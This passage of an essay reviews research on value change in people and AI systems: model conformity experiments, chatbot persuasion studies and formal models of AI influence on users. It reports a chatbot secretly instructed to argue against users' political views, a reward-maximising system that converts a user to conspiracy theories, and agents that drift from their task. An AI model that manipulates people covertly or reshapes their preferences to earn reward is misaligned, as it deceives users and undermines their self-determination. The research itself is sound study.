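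The other theorem is about bargaining. Suppose the arborist places 0.8 of the orange's value on the seeds and 0.2 on the rind, and the baker does the reverse. Each gets 0.5 if they split both parts evenly, but 0.8 if the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind. London and Mohseni assume that bargainers reach the Nash solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here that product rises from 0.25 to 0.64. According to the theorem, both sides gain on average from refinement if there is some chance that their priorities differ. In a simple version of the model, the gains are largest when the two sides want entirely different parts.

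The proof of this theorem moves from "some new division is better for both sides" to "the Nash solution is better for both sides", which is a weak step. Suppose the old division gave each side 5, and the new possibilities include 6 for each, or 4.5 for one and 9 for the other. The products are 36 and 40.5, so the second division ranks higher under the Nash rule, even though it leaves one side worse off than before. Both sides gain in the orange example, but the general claim needs a better argument.

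### Refining values and replacing them

Refining a value is different from acquiring guilt to get a loan. London and Mohseni assume that the value Ruth gives an option now equals the average of the values she thinks she might give it after reflection. She can expect to change her mind, but not in any particular direction. Hanson similarly argued that estimates of deep values should follow a random walk. But if Ruth sets out to acquire guilt, she knows in advance that she will come to like betrayal less.

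The two cases also differ in how the earlier self would judge the result. If someone had pointed out to the baker at the start that the orange had seeds and a rind, he would have chosen the rind then too. But while Ruth cares only about money, she would keep Ana's profits, and once she can feel guilt, she won't. Her old values favour becoming able to feel guilt but oppose what the guilt later makes her do. London and Mohseni exclude cases like Ruth's, because their results concern commitments that the agent already endorses and comes to specify more precisely.

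Refinement also doesn't require other people. London and Mohseni allow it to come from introspection, conversation or a third party's advice, and their first theorem applies equally to someone living alone. Their theorems about games and bargaining show that people who deal with others have an extra reason to refine their values, but not that other people usually prompt the refinement.

### From a reason to a cause

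People's values don't change just because the change would benefit them. Ruth can't decide on Monday to feel 1.5 units of guilt by Friday. Some process has to lead from the benefit to the change, and the trust game is compatible with several. She might deliberately join a strict religious community, expecting it to give her a conscience. Bostrom gives a similar example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Ruth's parents might have taught her to feel guilty because they knew that people lend to those who do. She might have come to value honesty because it so often led to rewards, as Rigoli's theory of conditioned reinforcement would suggest. Or honest people might have become more common without any individual's values changing.

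These explanations lead to different predictions. If Ruth acquired guilt through reward, she should have become more honest after she started borrowing. If her parents taught it to her, she should have felt it before then. If selection is responsible, we should find honest people succeeding more often, but not dishonest people becoming honest. Under all three, guilt should be more common where people can get to know one another's characters than where they deal with strangers once. Real guilt should also stop Ruth from cheating when Ana can't find out. If she shares the profits only when Ana can check the accounts, she has changed her behaviour without changing her values.

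The trust game shows that a perfectly consistent agent can have a reason to change its values because of another agent, one that a repair procedure cannot represent. But Ruth needn't adopt any of Ana's values. Ana may feel no guilt herself and only want Ruth to feel it. The game therefore supports the broad version of the causal claim, which covers anything others do to change a person's values. It supports the narrower version only if Ana urges Ruth to value honesty. To find out how much value change happens this way, researchers would have to measure how often people need trust that contracts can't provide, how well they can see one another's guilt, and how easily they can acquire it. Some of the models let the ability to detect honesty evolve, but they are theoretical and measure none of these three things in real people.

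## Value change among AI systems, and between AI systems and people

Researchers can rarely give people new companions and follow their values for years, but they can give copies of one AI system different companions and ask every copy the same questions. Most of these experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models first to predict large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers and judgements of which answers are better.

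### What "value" means for a language model

In these experiments, a model's value is a tendency in its answers or actions, such as how strongly it endorses equality when someone asks for advice. Researchers can measure this tendency without assuming that the model cares about anything. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that a model has a range of tendencies instead of one fixed position, because it learns from the writing of a whole population. The setting and the model's reasoning affect which tendency appears in a given answer.

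Other agents' messages in a conversation can change a model's next answer without altering the trained model. A new conversation starts with the old tendencies, unless the system has stored a memory of the previous one. Ruth's vegetarianism counted as value change because she turned down the burger even when she was alone. By that standard, a shift that vanishes when the conversation ends is only a change in behaviour.

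### How a disturbance spreads between agents

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how far a change in some agents' expressed values spreads to others. They took 56 values from a survey by Schwartz and prepared ten yes-or-no questions about each, such as "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?" for equality. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 10, with 10 the strongest endorsement of the value.

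They represent a group of agents as a graph. Each point is one agent giving one answer, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second agent sees the first one's answer before it replies. In the basic test, an agent sees answers from five others. The researchers tell some of the five to take an extreme position, for example to dislike equality very much, and then fit a straight line

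y = βx + c,

where x is the average score of the answers the agent sees and y is the score of its own answer. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. If β is 0.5 and the others' average falls from 8 to 2, the agent's own score falls by 3.

Averaged over all the values, susceptibility was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3 8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. All five are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the numbers may not apply to those. Values also differed a great deal within one model. These are the averages for Qwen3 8B, grouped into Schwartz's ten basic values:

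| Basic value | Average β |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.70 |
| Tradition | 0.68 |
| Achievement | 0.63 |
| Security | 0.62 |
| Self-direction | 0.62 |
| Power | 0.60 |
| Conformity | 0.48 |
| Benevolence | 0.47 |
| Universalism | 0.42 |
| Hedonism | 0.42 |

Concern for other people (benevolence and universalism) changed less under influence than most other values. Among the 56 narrower values, preserving one's public image had a β of 1.05 and detachment from worldly concerns had a β of 0.99, so the agent moved about as far as its companions did. Social power, true friendship and self-discipline hardly changed. Liu and colleagues think that widely shared values are harder to shift. Alternatively, developers may deliberately train models to be fair and kind, which would make those tendencies harder to change.

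Liu and colleagues tested what happens over several steps by arranging agents in layers of five, with each layer reading the previous layer's answers, and disturbing only the first layer. If the linear relationship held at every step, each layer would pass on a fraction β of the disturbance. After three more layers, 94 per cent would remain for a value with a β of 0.98, 21 per cent for one with a β of 0.59, and 2 per cent for one with a β of 0.28. The experiment showed the same pattern, with the disturbance persisting for the value with the highest β and soon dying out for the one with the lowest. β therefore works much like a person's susceptibility in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

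They also disturbed a single agent in chains, stars, trees and denser networks. They measured the effect as system susceptibility, which is the change in the final agents' scores divided by the size of the disturbance. It averaged 0.1 for four values with a high β, so pushing one agent by 8 points would change the final scores by 0.8 on average. But in a quarter of these tests, at least one final agent moved by more than 30 per cent of the disturbance. Agents at the centre of a network affected the outcome more than those at the edge. A disturbed agent had less effect if it also heard from many undisturbed ones.

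Liu and colleagues tested whether these agents give way to anyone who sounds confident. They told the companions to be opinionated and confident without mentioning any value. The agent's score then varied by 1.94 points on average, compared with 6.12 when the companions expressed an extreme value. So about two thirds of the variation depended on what the companions valued.

It is less clear that the agent adopted anything. Its standard instructions were to examine the other agents' answers and then give an updated one, so β partly measures how well it follows instructions. The same problem affects a more realistic test, in which one agent planned an opinion piece, a second drafted it and a third polished it. When the researchers told only the planner to value detachment, the outline scored 7 out of 7 for that value and the finished piece scored 6.89. Without the instruction, both scored 3.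 But the second agent's job was to write up the outline, and the third was told not to add new claims, so both could have preserved the value without adopting it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the values agents express.

### Changes of mind with and without company

In *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and tried to agree on who was to blame. GPT revised 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of its verdicts, while Claude and Gemini revised 28 to 41 per cent. The models agreed much more often when they spoke in turn than when they all answered at once, and speaking order had a strong effect.

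The models also appealed to different values. GPT stressed personal autonomy and direct communication, while Claude and Gemini preferred empathetic dialogue. Appeals to some values were more effective at changing verdicts than appeals to others. But a model can change its verdict without changing its values, for example if another model points out a detail it had overlooked.

Some of these revisions might also have happened without any discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using exam questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, the copies changed their own 37 per cent of the time. Of the 3,277 answers that did not change, the copies abandoned 960 (29 per cent) for another copy's answer once they saw what the others had chosen. They abandoned a further 487 only when they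 saw the others' reasoning too.

By this count, the other copies caused 1,447 changes, and reconsideration alone produced 1,923. Without the comparison, a researcher would have seen 2,436 changes after the model saw the other answers and might have attributed them all to conformity. The balance differs greatly between models, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers when reconsidering alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent. These figures don't estimate value change, because exam questions have right answers, but they show why a study of values needs a comparison group of agents that reconsider alone.

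### Secret and public votes

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, people follow others because the others may know better. In normative conformity, they follow others to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for both in six models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They told a model that it was voting with 19 other people on whether to display an apple or a banana, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. They then changed the prompt one sentence at a time and counted how often the model voted with its colleagues.

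Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a public ballot but conformed much more when the vote would count in its performance review. Five models conformed more when their colleagues had relevant information, having seen the room and noted its lighting and wall colour. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't conform in any of these tests, but in another test it moved towards the view of a speaker the group had backed in earlier discussions.

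The two kinds of conformity may also work differently inside a model. Bito and colleagues compared how the sentence about a public ballot and the sentence about better-informed colleagues changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. The two changes pointed in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers, although both led to the same vote.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the colleagues in such tests are only lines of text. They can't respond to the model or affect anything at stake for it, so there is no real group whose norms it could be following. The paper suggests putting models in groups whose members can reward or punish disagreement.

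The difference between secret and public votes matters for value change even if that objection is right. A model that switches to bananas only when others will see its vote is like Ruth, who eats vegetarian food with her hosts and a burger at lunch. Researchers who record only what agents say in front of one another can't tell this kind of compliance from a change in what the agents favour.

### Simulated societies

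Agents without a definite position seem easy to influence. Choi, Kim and colleagues simulated more than 2,500 debates on contentious topics in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, and found that agents instructed to be neutral came to take sides and showed significant conformity to the group.

Values changed much less in a larger simulation of agents with assigned values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 characters from respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (putting economic and physical security first) to self-expression. The characters held 3,895 conversations about topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. After each conversation, they stored a summary of the discussion and its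 effect on their values, so changes could accumulate.

By the stricter of two measures, 1.9 per cent of the characters drifted when GPT-4o played them, 3.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4 per cent with Gemma 4 E4B. Far more of the characters, over half, didn't express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. In a smaller test with 82 characters, removing details such as age, religion and occupation raised GPT-4o's success rate from 44 to 71 per cent, which suggests that the model's existing associations with those details were overriding the assigned values.

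The method probably misses some influence. Atif and colleagues compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two and averages only about six conversations, so a late change would count for less. A character persuaded by its partner in the first conversation would count as failing to express its values, not as drifting. Still, if other agents influenced these characters as strongly as in *ValueFlow*, more than a few per cent of the characters should have drifted. One difference is that agents in *ValueFlow* saw several extreme answers to the same question they had to answer, while these characters talked to one partner at a time about practical policies.

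Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, studied the opposite relationship, the effect of agents' values on their group. Their simulation, CIVA, has 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o, who work in three factories and can share information, give gifts or attack one another. Each resident needs about one unit of resources a day to survive. A factory with n workers produces the fraction

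1/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

of its capacity, and the three capacities add up to 25. If the residents spread out evenly, they produce about 17 units a day and consume about 25, so some will eventually starve unless they organise themselves better.

Zhang and colleagues used instructions to strengthen or weaken one value at a time. When they weakened benevolence or security in everyone, the population quickly collapsed. Strengthening the desire for power or stimulation kept the population low, and weakening tradition produced a brief boom. The effects weren't always proportional to the number of residents whose values were changed. The community's prospects changed abruptly when about a quarter of residents lacked benevolence or about three quarters had a stronger desire for power.

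These results show why it matters if influence changes a minority of agents, but they can't show where values come from, because the experimenters chose the values. In a mixed community, selection could also change which values are common, since residents who run out of resources disappear.

### Training and forgotten goals

Lasting changes in an AI model's values happen mainly in training. *Value Drifts* tracks the values that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models expressed at successive points in the training that follows text prediction. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the next, preference optimisation, it learns to produce answers that people or other models prefer. Fine-tuning generally established the model's values, and preference optimisation rarely changed them much. When the researchers built a preference dataset around particular values,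 different training algorithms produced different values from the same data.

An agent working alone can also lose sight of its goal without any new training. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall task. Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to plan a vegetarian dinner for six within an hour. Each of its searches seems reasonable, but it spends the whole hour comparing lentils and never produces a plan. The same thing happens in teams when an agent puts its own role ahead of the task. For example, an agent responsible for checking recipes might keep rejecting them after the guests arrive. An agent that has drifted may return to the original goal if someone reminds it, so goal drift needn't be a lasting change in its values.

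Whether other agents cause most value change in AI systems depends on how much of the systems' training counts as interaction. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and developers choose the examples, the feedback and the algorithm. If all of this counts, then other agents cause nearly all lasting value change in AI systems. But this is nearly true by definition, because other agents make trained models.

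The narrower version, in which an agent comes to value what others value, fits fine-tuning fairly well. A model trained to imitate thousands of considerate answers comes to give considerate answers to new questions. The nearest human equivalent is socialisation, though parents can't adjust a child's brain directly. But the result of fine-tuning depends on the training algorithm as well as the values in the data.

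The evidence that AI systems change one another's values by talking is much weaker. They clearly change one another's answers, but often because they have been told to take others into account, and the change usually lasts only as long as the conversation. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should treat alignment as a dynamic and social process, because interacting agents may come to act against human values. The paper relies largely on research about human groups. Its concern would be more pressing if agents remembered their conversations for a long time, or if developers trained new models on those conversations.

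These experiments also provide little evidence about the critical part of the claim. A model can imitate its training examples or its companions without having inconsistent preferences, so a procedure for repairing inconsistencies would leave out both kinds of change. But none of the experiments tested whether a model changes its values after noticing a contradiction, so they can't show how common that is compared with imitation.

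### How far chatbots change people's opinions

Chatbots can be very persuasive when people argue with them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a British study from June 2026 in which AI systems shifted people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But he finds no evidence of similar influence outside such studies.

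Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested one explanation, that people seldom have these conversations in ordinary life. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some continued with the ordinary version, while others used one secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

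| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect on support was too small to distinguish from zero, mainly, it seems, because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 per cent still never saw a mention. If the covert arguments had no effect on those people, the average effect on everyone else was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

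The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people may have seen the covert arguments weeks earlier. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Participants' attitudes to social media improved by 0.17 standard deviations, and were still 0.10 standard deviations higher three weeks later. Some of the 21 points would probably have faded too.

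Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chatbot that hid its purpose came closer to manipulating people, by this definition, and was much less effective.

Opinions about basic income are a poor measure of values. Velez and colleagues chose the subject partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Suppose Ruth supports basic income because she cares about equality and expects AI to take people's jobs. A chatbot could change her mind by convincing her that the jobs are safe, without changing how much she cares about equality. One of the three survey questions, whether everyone should have a guaranteed income large enough to live on, is closer to a value, but people's answers could still depend on what they think it would cost.

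If Bardi and Goodwin are right that persuasion works mainly on weakly held values, an hour with a chatbot should change Ruth's concern for equality much less than her view of one policy. The conversation might also make her less sure of her views without giving her new ones. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but didn't raise it when the AI tried to strengthen their views.

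### A loop between models and their users

The persuasion experiments measure only AI's influence on people, but people also influence AI, because developers train new models on what people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this creates a feedback loop. Models learn people's views, repeat them back, and then learn the reinforced views, until the range of opinion narrows and becomes hard to widen again.

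In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes their own new observations, tells the AI what they believe, and hears its summary of everyone's beliefs. The AI gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own.

The trouble is double counting. When the AI agrees with Ruth, part of its confidence came from her, but she treats it as independent evidence. She becomes more confident and tells the AI so, and it passes her extra confidence on to everyone, including her. Each trip round the loop multiplies the old confidence by

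(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, this is 0.25, so the echo fades, new observations gradually correct old mistakes, and everyone converges on the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4. The echo quadruples on every trip while new observations arrive only at a steady rate, so early mistakes become permanent. The dividing line between these outcomes is 1, which 100 users reach when both weights are 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a summary less as the group behind it grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

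The theorem concerns beliefs that can be true or false. There might be no true answer to how much animals matter, but if the users were discussing that question, the same loop could still make them certain of whatever view they happened to favour early on. This can happen even if nobody in the model has inconsistent preferences, and we can't predict the AI's effect on Ruth without including the users' effect on the AI. If the loop exists, a model of one agent leaves it out.

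Qiu and colleagues began with a simulation. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played users with opinions taken from Reddit, and another copy played an expert who read all their opinions and announced a summary. On all four topics, the users ended up close together near one extreme. In one case, their average started near the middle of the scale and ended around 0.9, which simple averaging can't explain. But the prompts specified how far the users should trust the expert, and one small model played every part, so that model's biases may have determined where the users ended up.

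They then analysed about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in people's messages. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after new versions arrived, but only two results were statistically significant.

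These data show what people discuss with a chatbot, which may have little to do with what they value. Someone who stops asking about scripture and starts asking for help with spreadsheets may be just as religious as before. A new version of the chatbot may also attract different requests because it is good at different things. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and suggest a better test, in which a browser extension changes what a chatbot tells randomly chosen users.

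## What a multi-agent account of value drift must contain

Researchers could measure how much a chatbot affects users' values by changing what it tells a randomly chosen group of them. This experiment couldn't show how the chatbot's influence combines with that of friends, private experience and people's own attempts to be consistent, so researchers need a model that includes all of these causes.

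*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contains the closest existing model, a simulation of 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. At every step, a person's values shift slightly at random, move towards both the average of their neighbours' values and the assistant's picture of them, and adjust to the person's surroundings. But nobody in the simulation repairs an inconsistency in their values, makes or drops a friend, is born, or dies.

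### A minimal model

A model that includes repair has to be able to represent cycles, which it can't do with a single number for each value. So let xᵢ(t) list, for each pair of values, how strongly agent i puts one above the other at time t. Her values then change as follows:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + rᵢ[R(xᵢ(t)) − xᵢ(t)] + eᵢ(t) + sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(t)[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

The term with rᵢ is internal repair, in which the agent moves a fraction rᵢ of the way towards R(x), the output of a repair procedure such as HodgeRank. Private experience, eᵢ(t), is the change that would have occurred had she met nobody in that period. The last term is social influence. The agent gives agent j a share wᵢⱼ of her attention and moves a fraction sᵢ of the way towards the weighted average of the values of everyone she meets, who can include an AI assistant.

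Ties change as well, because people see less of friends they disagree with. Starnini and colleagues call models with this feature coevolutionary, since opinions affect who is connected to whom and connections affect opinions. In a simple version, at each step we multiply each share of a person's attention by k for every unit of disagreement, then rescale the shares to add up to 1. Suppose k is ½, and Ruth gives equal attention to Ana, who agrees with her, and Tom, who is one unit away. Their shares become 2/3 and 1/3 after one step, and 4/5 and 1/5 after two if nobody's values change.

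Finally, the set of agents A changes as some leave (L) and others join (N):

A(t+1) = A(t) − L(t) + N(t).

Selection works through L and N.

Suppose Ruth, while she still eats meat, pays extra for the goose her family always has at Christmas, so she puts tradition above thrift. She won't pay extra for free-range eggs, so she puts thrift above animals. But she refuses her grandmother's veal, so she puts animals above tradition. Tom is consistent, with strengths of 1, −4 and 3 for the same three comparisons, where a minus sign reverses the order. If r is 0.5, s is 0.2, Tom is the only person she meets and nothing else happens to her, one month changes her values like this:

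| | Tradition over thrift | Thrift over animals | Animals over tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Change from repair | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Change from Tom | −0.6 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Ruth next month | 2.4 | −1 | 0.4 |

She now puts animals first, tradition second and thrift last.

### What data would estimate it

| Term | Meaning | Data |
|---|---|---|
| rᵢ | How much of her inconsistency an agent removes per period | Choices between pairs of values, before and after researchers show a random half of participants their own contradictions |
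| eᵢ(t) | Change without contact | Repeated surveys of people who did and didn't have a chance experience, such as an illness |
| sᵢ | How far she moves towards those she meets | Randomly assigned companions, with later tests in private |
| wᵢⱼ(t) | Whom she pays attention to | Records of who spends time with whom |
| k | How much disagreement weakens a tie | The same records over several years, with both people's values |
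| L(t), N(t) | Who leaves and who joins | Births, deaths and moves, with the values of those involved |

Random assignment matters because friends may agree without having influenced each other. Even a chance event like an illness brings contact with other people, such as nurses and visitors.

Most existing surveys would not measure the repair term, because respondents rank or rate their values, and neither method can reveal cycles. To find cycles, researchers would have to ask respondents to compare values two at a time.

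A commenter on Nora Ammann's *Premise one* (2023) thinks polling people at various ages would settle whether their values change. Repeated polls of the same people could show that their values had changed, but not which term in the account was responsible.

Behaviour is also unreliable evidence of what someone values. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe an employee who values honesty but temporarily withholds information from a client on a manager's instructions. Anyone who inferred her values from that period alone would conclude that she had stopped caring about honesty. Tzeng and Dignum also point out that two people may both want what is good for the community, yet one defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs while the other opposes it.

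Tzeng and Dignum consider multi-agent systems the right framework for alignment, mainly because people's values conflict and AI systems will have to negotiate between them. This reason would hold even if people never influenced each other's values.

### Why shares of causation may not add up

In Ruth's table, repair and Tom each account for half of the reversal of thrift over animals. Their shares add up because the formula adds its terms, but only over a single month. Her three strengths initially added up to 6, whereas consistent strengths would add up to 0. Over two months, repair alone would remove 75 per cent of that inconsistency, and Tom alone would remove 36 per cent if his own values stayed the same. Together they remove 91 per cent, not 111, because each reduces the inconsistency left for the other to act on.

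Causes can also depend on each other. Suppose Ruth's three preferences are equally strong and she wants to repair them with the fewest changes. As with her dishes, three repairs tie, and each puts a different value first. Ana puts animals first, and her example decides which repair Ruth chooses. Suppose also that Ruth would have ignored the example if she hadn't noticed her contradiction, and would have picked a repair at random if she hadn't known Ana. Her chance of coming to put animals first is then:

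| | With Ana's example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth notices the contradiction | 1 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't notice | 0 | 0 |

Without the contradiction, the chance falls from 1 to 0, so the contradiction seems to account for 100 per cent of the change. Without Ana, it falls from 1 to 1/3, so she seems to account for 67 per cent. We can make the shares add up to 100 per cent by averaging over the order in which we introduce the causes, as the Shapley value does in game theory. The contradiction then gets 2/3 of the credit and Ana gets 1/3. But this is a convention for dividing credit, and we can't use it to work out what would have happened in any particular case.

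The answer also depends on what would have replaced Ana. If Ruth would otherwise have followed Ben, who puts thrift first, the chance without Ana would have been 0, so Ana would account for 100 per cent too. In a town where everyone has noticed the same contradiction, who people's friends are could explain all the differences between their new values, even though nobody would have changed without the contradiction.

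The claim that value change is "mostly social" therefore needs a stated counterfactual. It could mean that most adults who changed their ranking of animals and tradition over ten years would have kept their old ranking if nobody had tried to influence them, or that most would have ended up with a different ranking if they had spent those years with randomly chosen companions. Ruth's case supports the second claim more strongly than the first, because without Ana she might still have changed, but probably in another direction.

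### When old and new values disagree

We could know everything that caused a change in someone's values and still not know whether it was an improvement. Ruth may approve of the change by her new values but condemn it by her old ones. Vojta Kovařík's *Values Form a Shifting Landscape* describes this problem with a score, f(v, u), for how much someone with values v would like to have values u. If that person could press a button to change their values permanently, they would choose the value system with the highest score. This needn't be the one they already have, since people can wish they were vegans without managing to become one.

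In Kovařík's example, Leela and Morty both eat meat and would both rather be vegans. After the change, Leela is glad she made it but Morty regrets it, so only Leela's old and new values agree.

Many steps that each seem neutral can also add up to a large loss. Suppose Ruth gives animals a weight of 1, and someone who gives them a weight of v scores a change to weight u as −100(u − v)². A jump from 1 to 0 scores −100 by her present values, so she would resist it. If she gets to 0 in ten steps of 0.1, each step scores only −1 by the values she holds at the time. With a hundred equal steps, each scores −0.01, and she may not notice any of them. But by her original values, ending at 0 scores −100.

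Kovařík calls a value system a stable point if every small change from it looks like a loss. By that definition, Ruth's values were stable at every point as they moved from 1 to 0. Stability protects her only if something makes her resist very small losses, and a friend who influences her a little every week may never trigger that resistance.

We can also use the landscape to state different aims for the future, such as finding the stable values that seem best from where we are now, or those that score highest by their own standards. A contented fanatic's values could do very well on the second test. And as Kovařík acknowledges, the scores can't distinguish abolishing slavery from brainwashing, because in both cases the change may be bad by the old values and good by the new ones.

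### Legitimate value change

Ammann proposes judging a value change by how it came about instead of where it led. She considers a change legitimate if the agent has good reason to accept the process that produced it. She suggests that this depends largely on how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, someone who suspects there is more to jazz than he can hear, and spends weeks listening until he loves it, has changed legitimately, unlike someone who comes to love jazz because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on her. Ammann finds the change harder to judge when a recommendation feed made someone obsessed with jazz. Nobody coerced them, but they didn't set out to change, and the company that designed the feed wanted to make money.

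This standard permits a lot of social influence. Ana may set an example, argue with Ruth and invite her to dinner, as long as Ruth can walk away. It forbids manipulation even when the result is good. It also seems to forbid some changes that people would welcome but couldn't stop halfway, as when someone has a child expecting to become more caring. Ammann accepts that some good outcomes will be ruled out. She wouldn't press a button that made everyone peaceful unless people could reverse the effect, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse. She presents self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete test.

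*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a workshop paper by Ammann, says that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor forestall legitimate change. The second duty is easier to overlook. Suppose a firm uses an AI system to choose job applicants by its existing criteria. A human recruiter might meet an unusual candidate and realise that the firm should care about something else. The AI system would reject that candidate more reliably than the recruiter would, and the firm might never learn that its criteria should change.

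### Models in which an AI system can change what people want

AI researchers often model decisions as a series of steps. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed formula determines the system's reward. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the formula depend on a person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. This state includes beliefs and emotions as well as values.

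In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates this at −100 beforehand, but once converted he rates each further showing at 100. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he didn't want it to.

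Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and none of them is satisfactory.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | It can pay to make him easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if he approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | It can lock in his first views |
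| Natural shifts | Bob's, as he would have been at each moment without the system | The system can't help him improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the system mustn't alter how his views develop | Often only inaction is left |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at the next step only | It can favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
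| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that could come about | Often only inaction is left |

An assistant that acts on someone's initial judgement can even cause them to abandon it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man wants to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. The assistant pushes him into poetry because that is his ambition. He comes to dislike it, but the assistant keeps him writing because his earlier self would have approved.

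Their own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence only if every version of the person rates the result at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Suppose Ruth could remain a meat-eater or become a vegetarian or a vegan, and all three versions rate the system doing nothing at 0. The rule would allow cooking lessons that they rate at 3, 2 and 1, but not a plan to serve her less meat that they rate at −1, 4 and 5. Every version has a veto, so the rule protects Ruth's present self from manipulation, but it also lets a version of her that may never exist block a change she wants.

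Several of these rules depend on how a person's views would develop if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this the views' natural evolution, but it includes the influence of other people. If a cult is recruiting Ruth, a system that mustn't change how her views would develop can't help her leave. If Tom uses the same assistant, it still influences Ruth through him even when she switches off her own copy.

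Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to societies by letting θ stand for a group's combined preferences, but combining them would hide much of what a multi-agent account has to explain. If Ruth's preference moves from 0 to ½ and Tom's from 1 to ½, both have changed but their average hasn't.

### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern that influence. They distinguish four layers of preference (short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values) and propose five constraints. An assistant must not cause too much conflict between the layers. The person should be able to endorse the result afterwards. Her preferences mustn't move too far from where they would have been under some baseline. Her factual errors mustn't grow. When the assistant is unsure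 what she wants, it should keep her options open.

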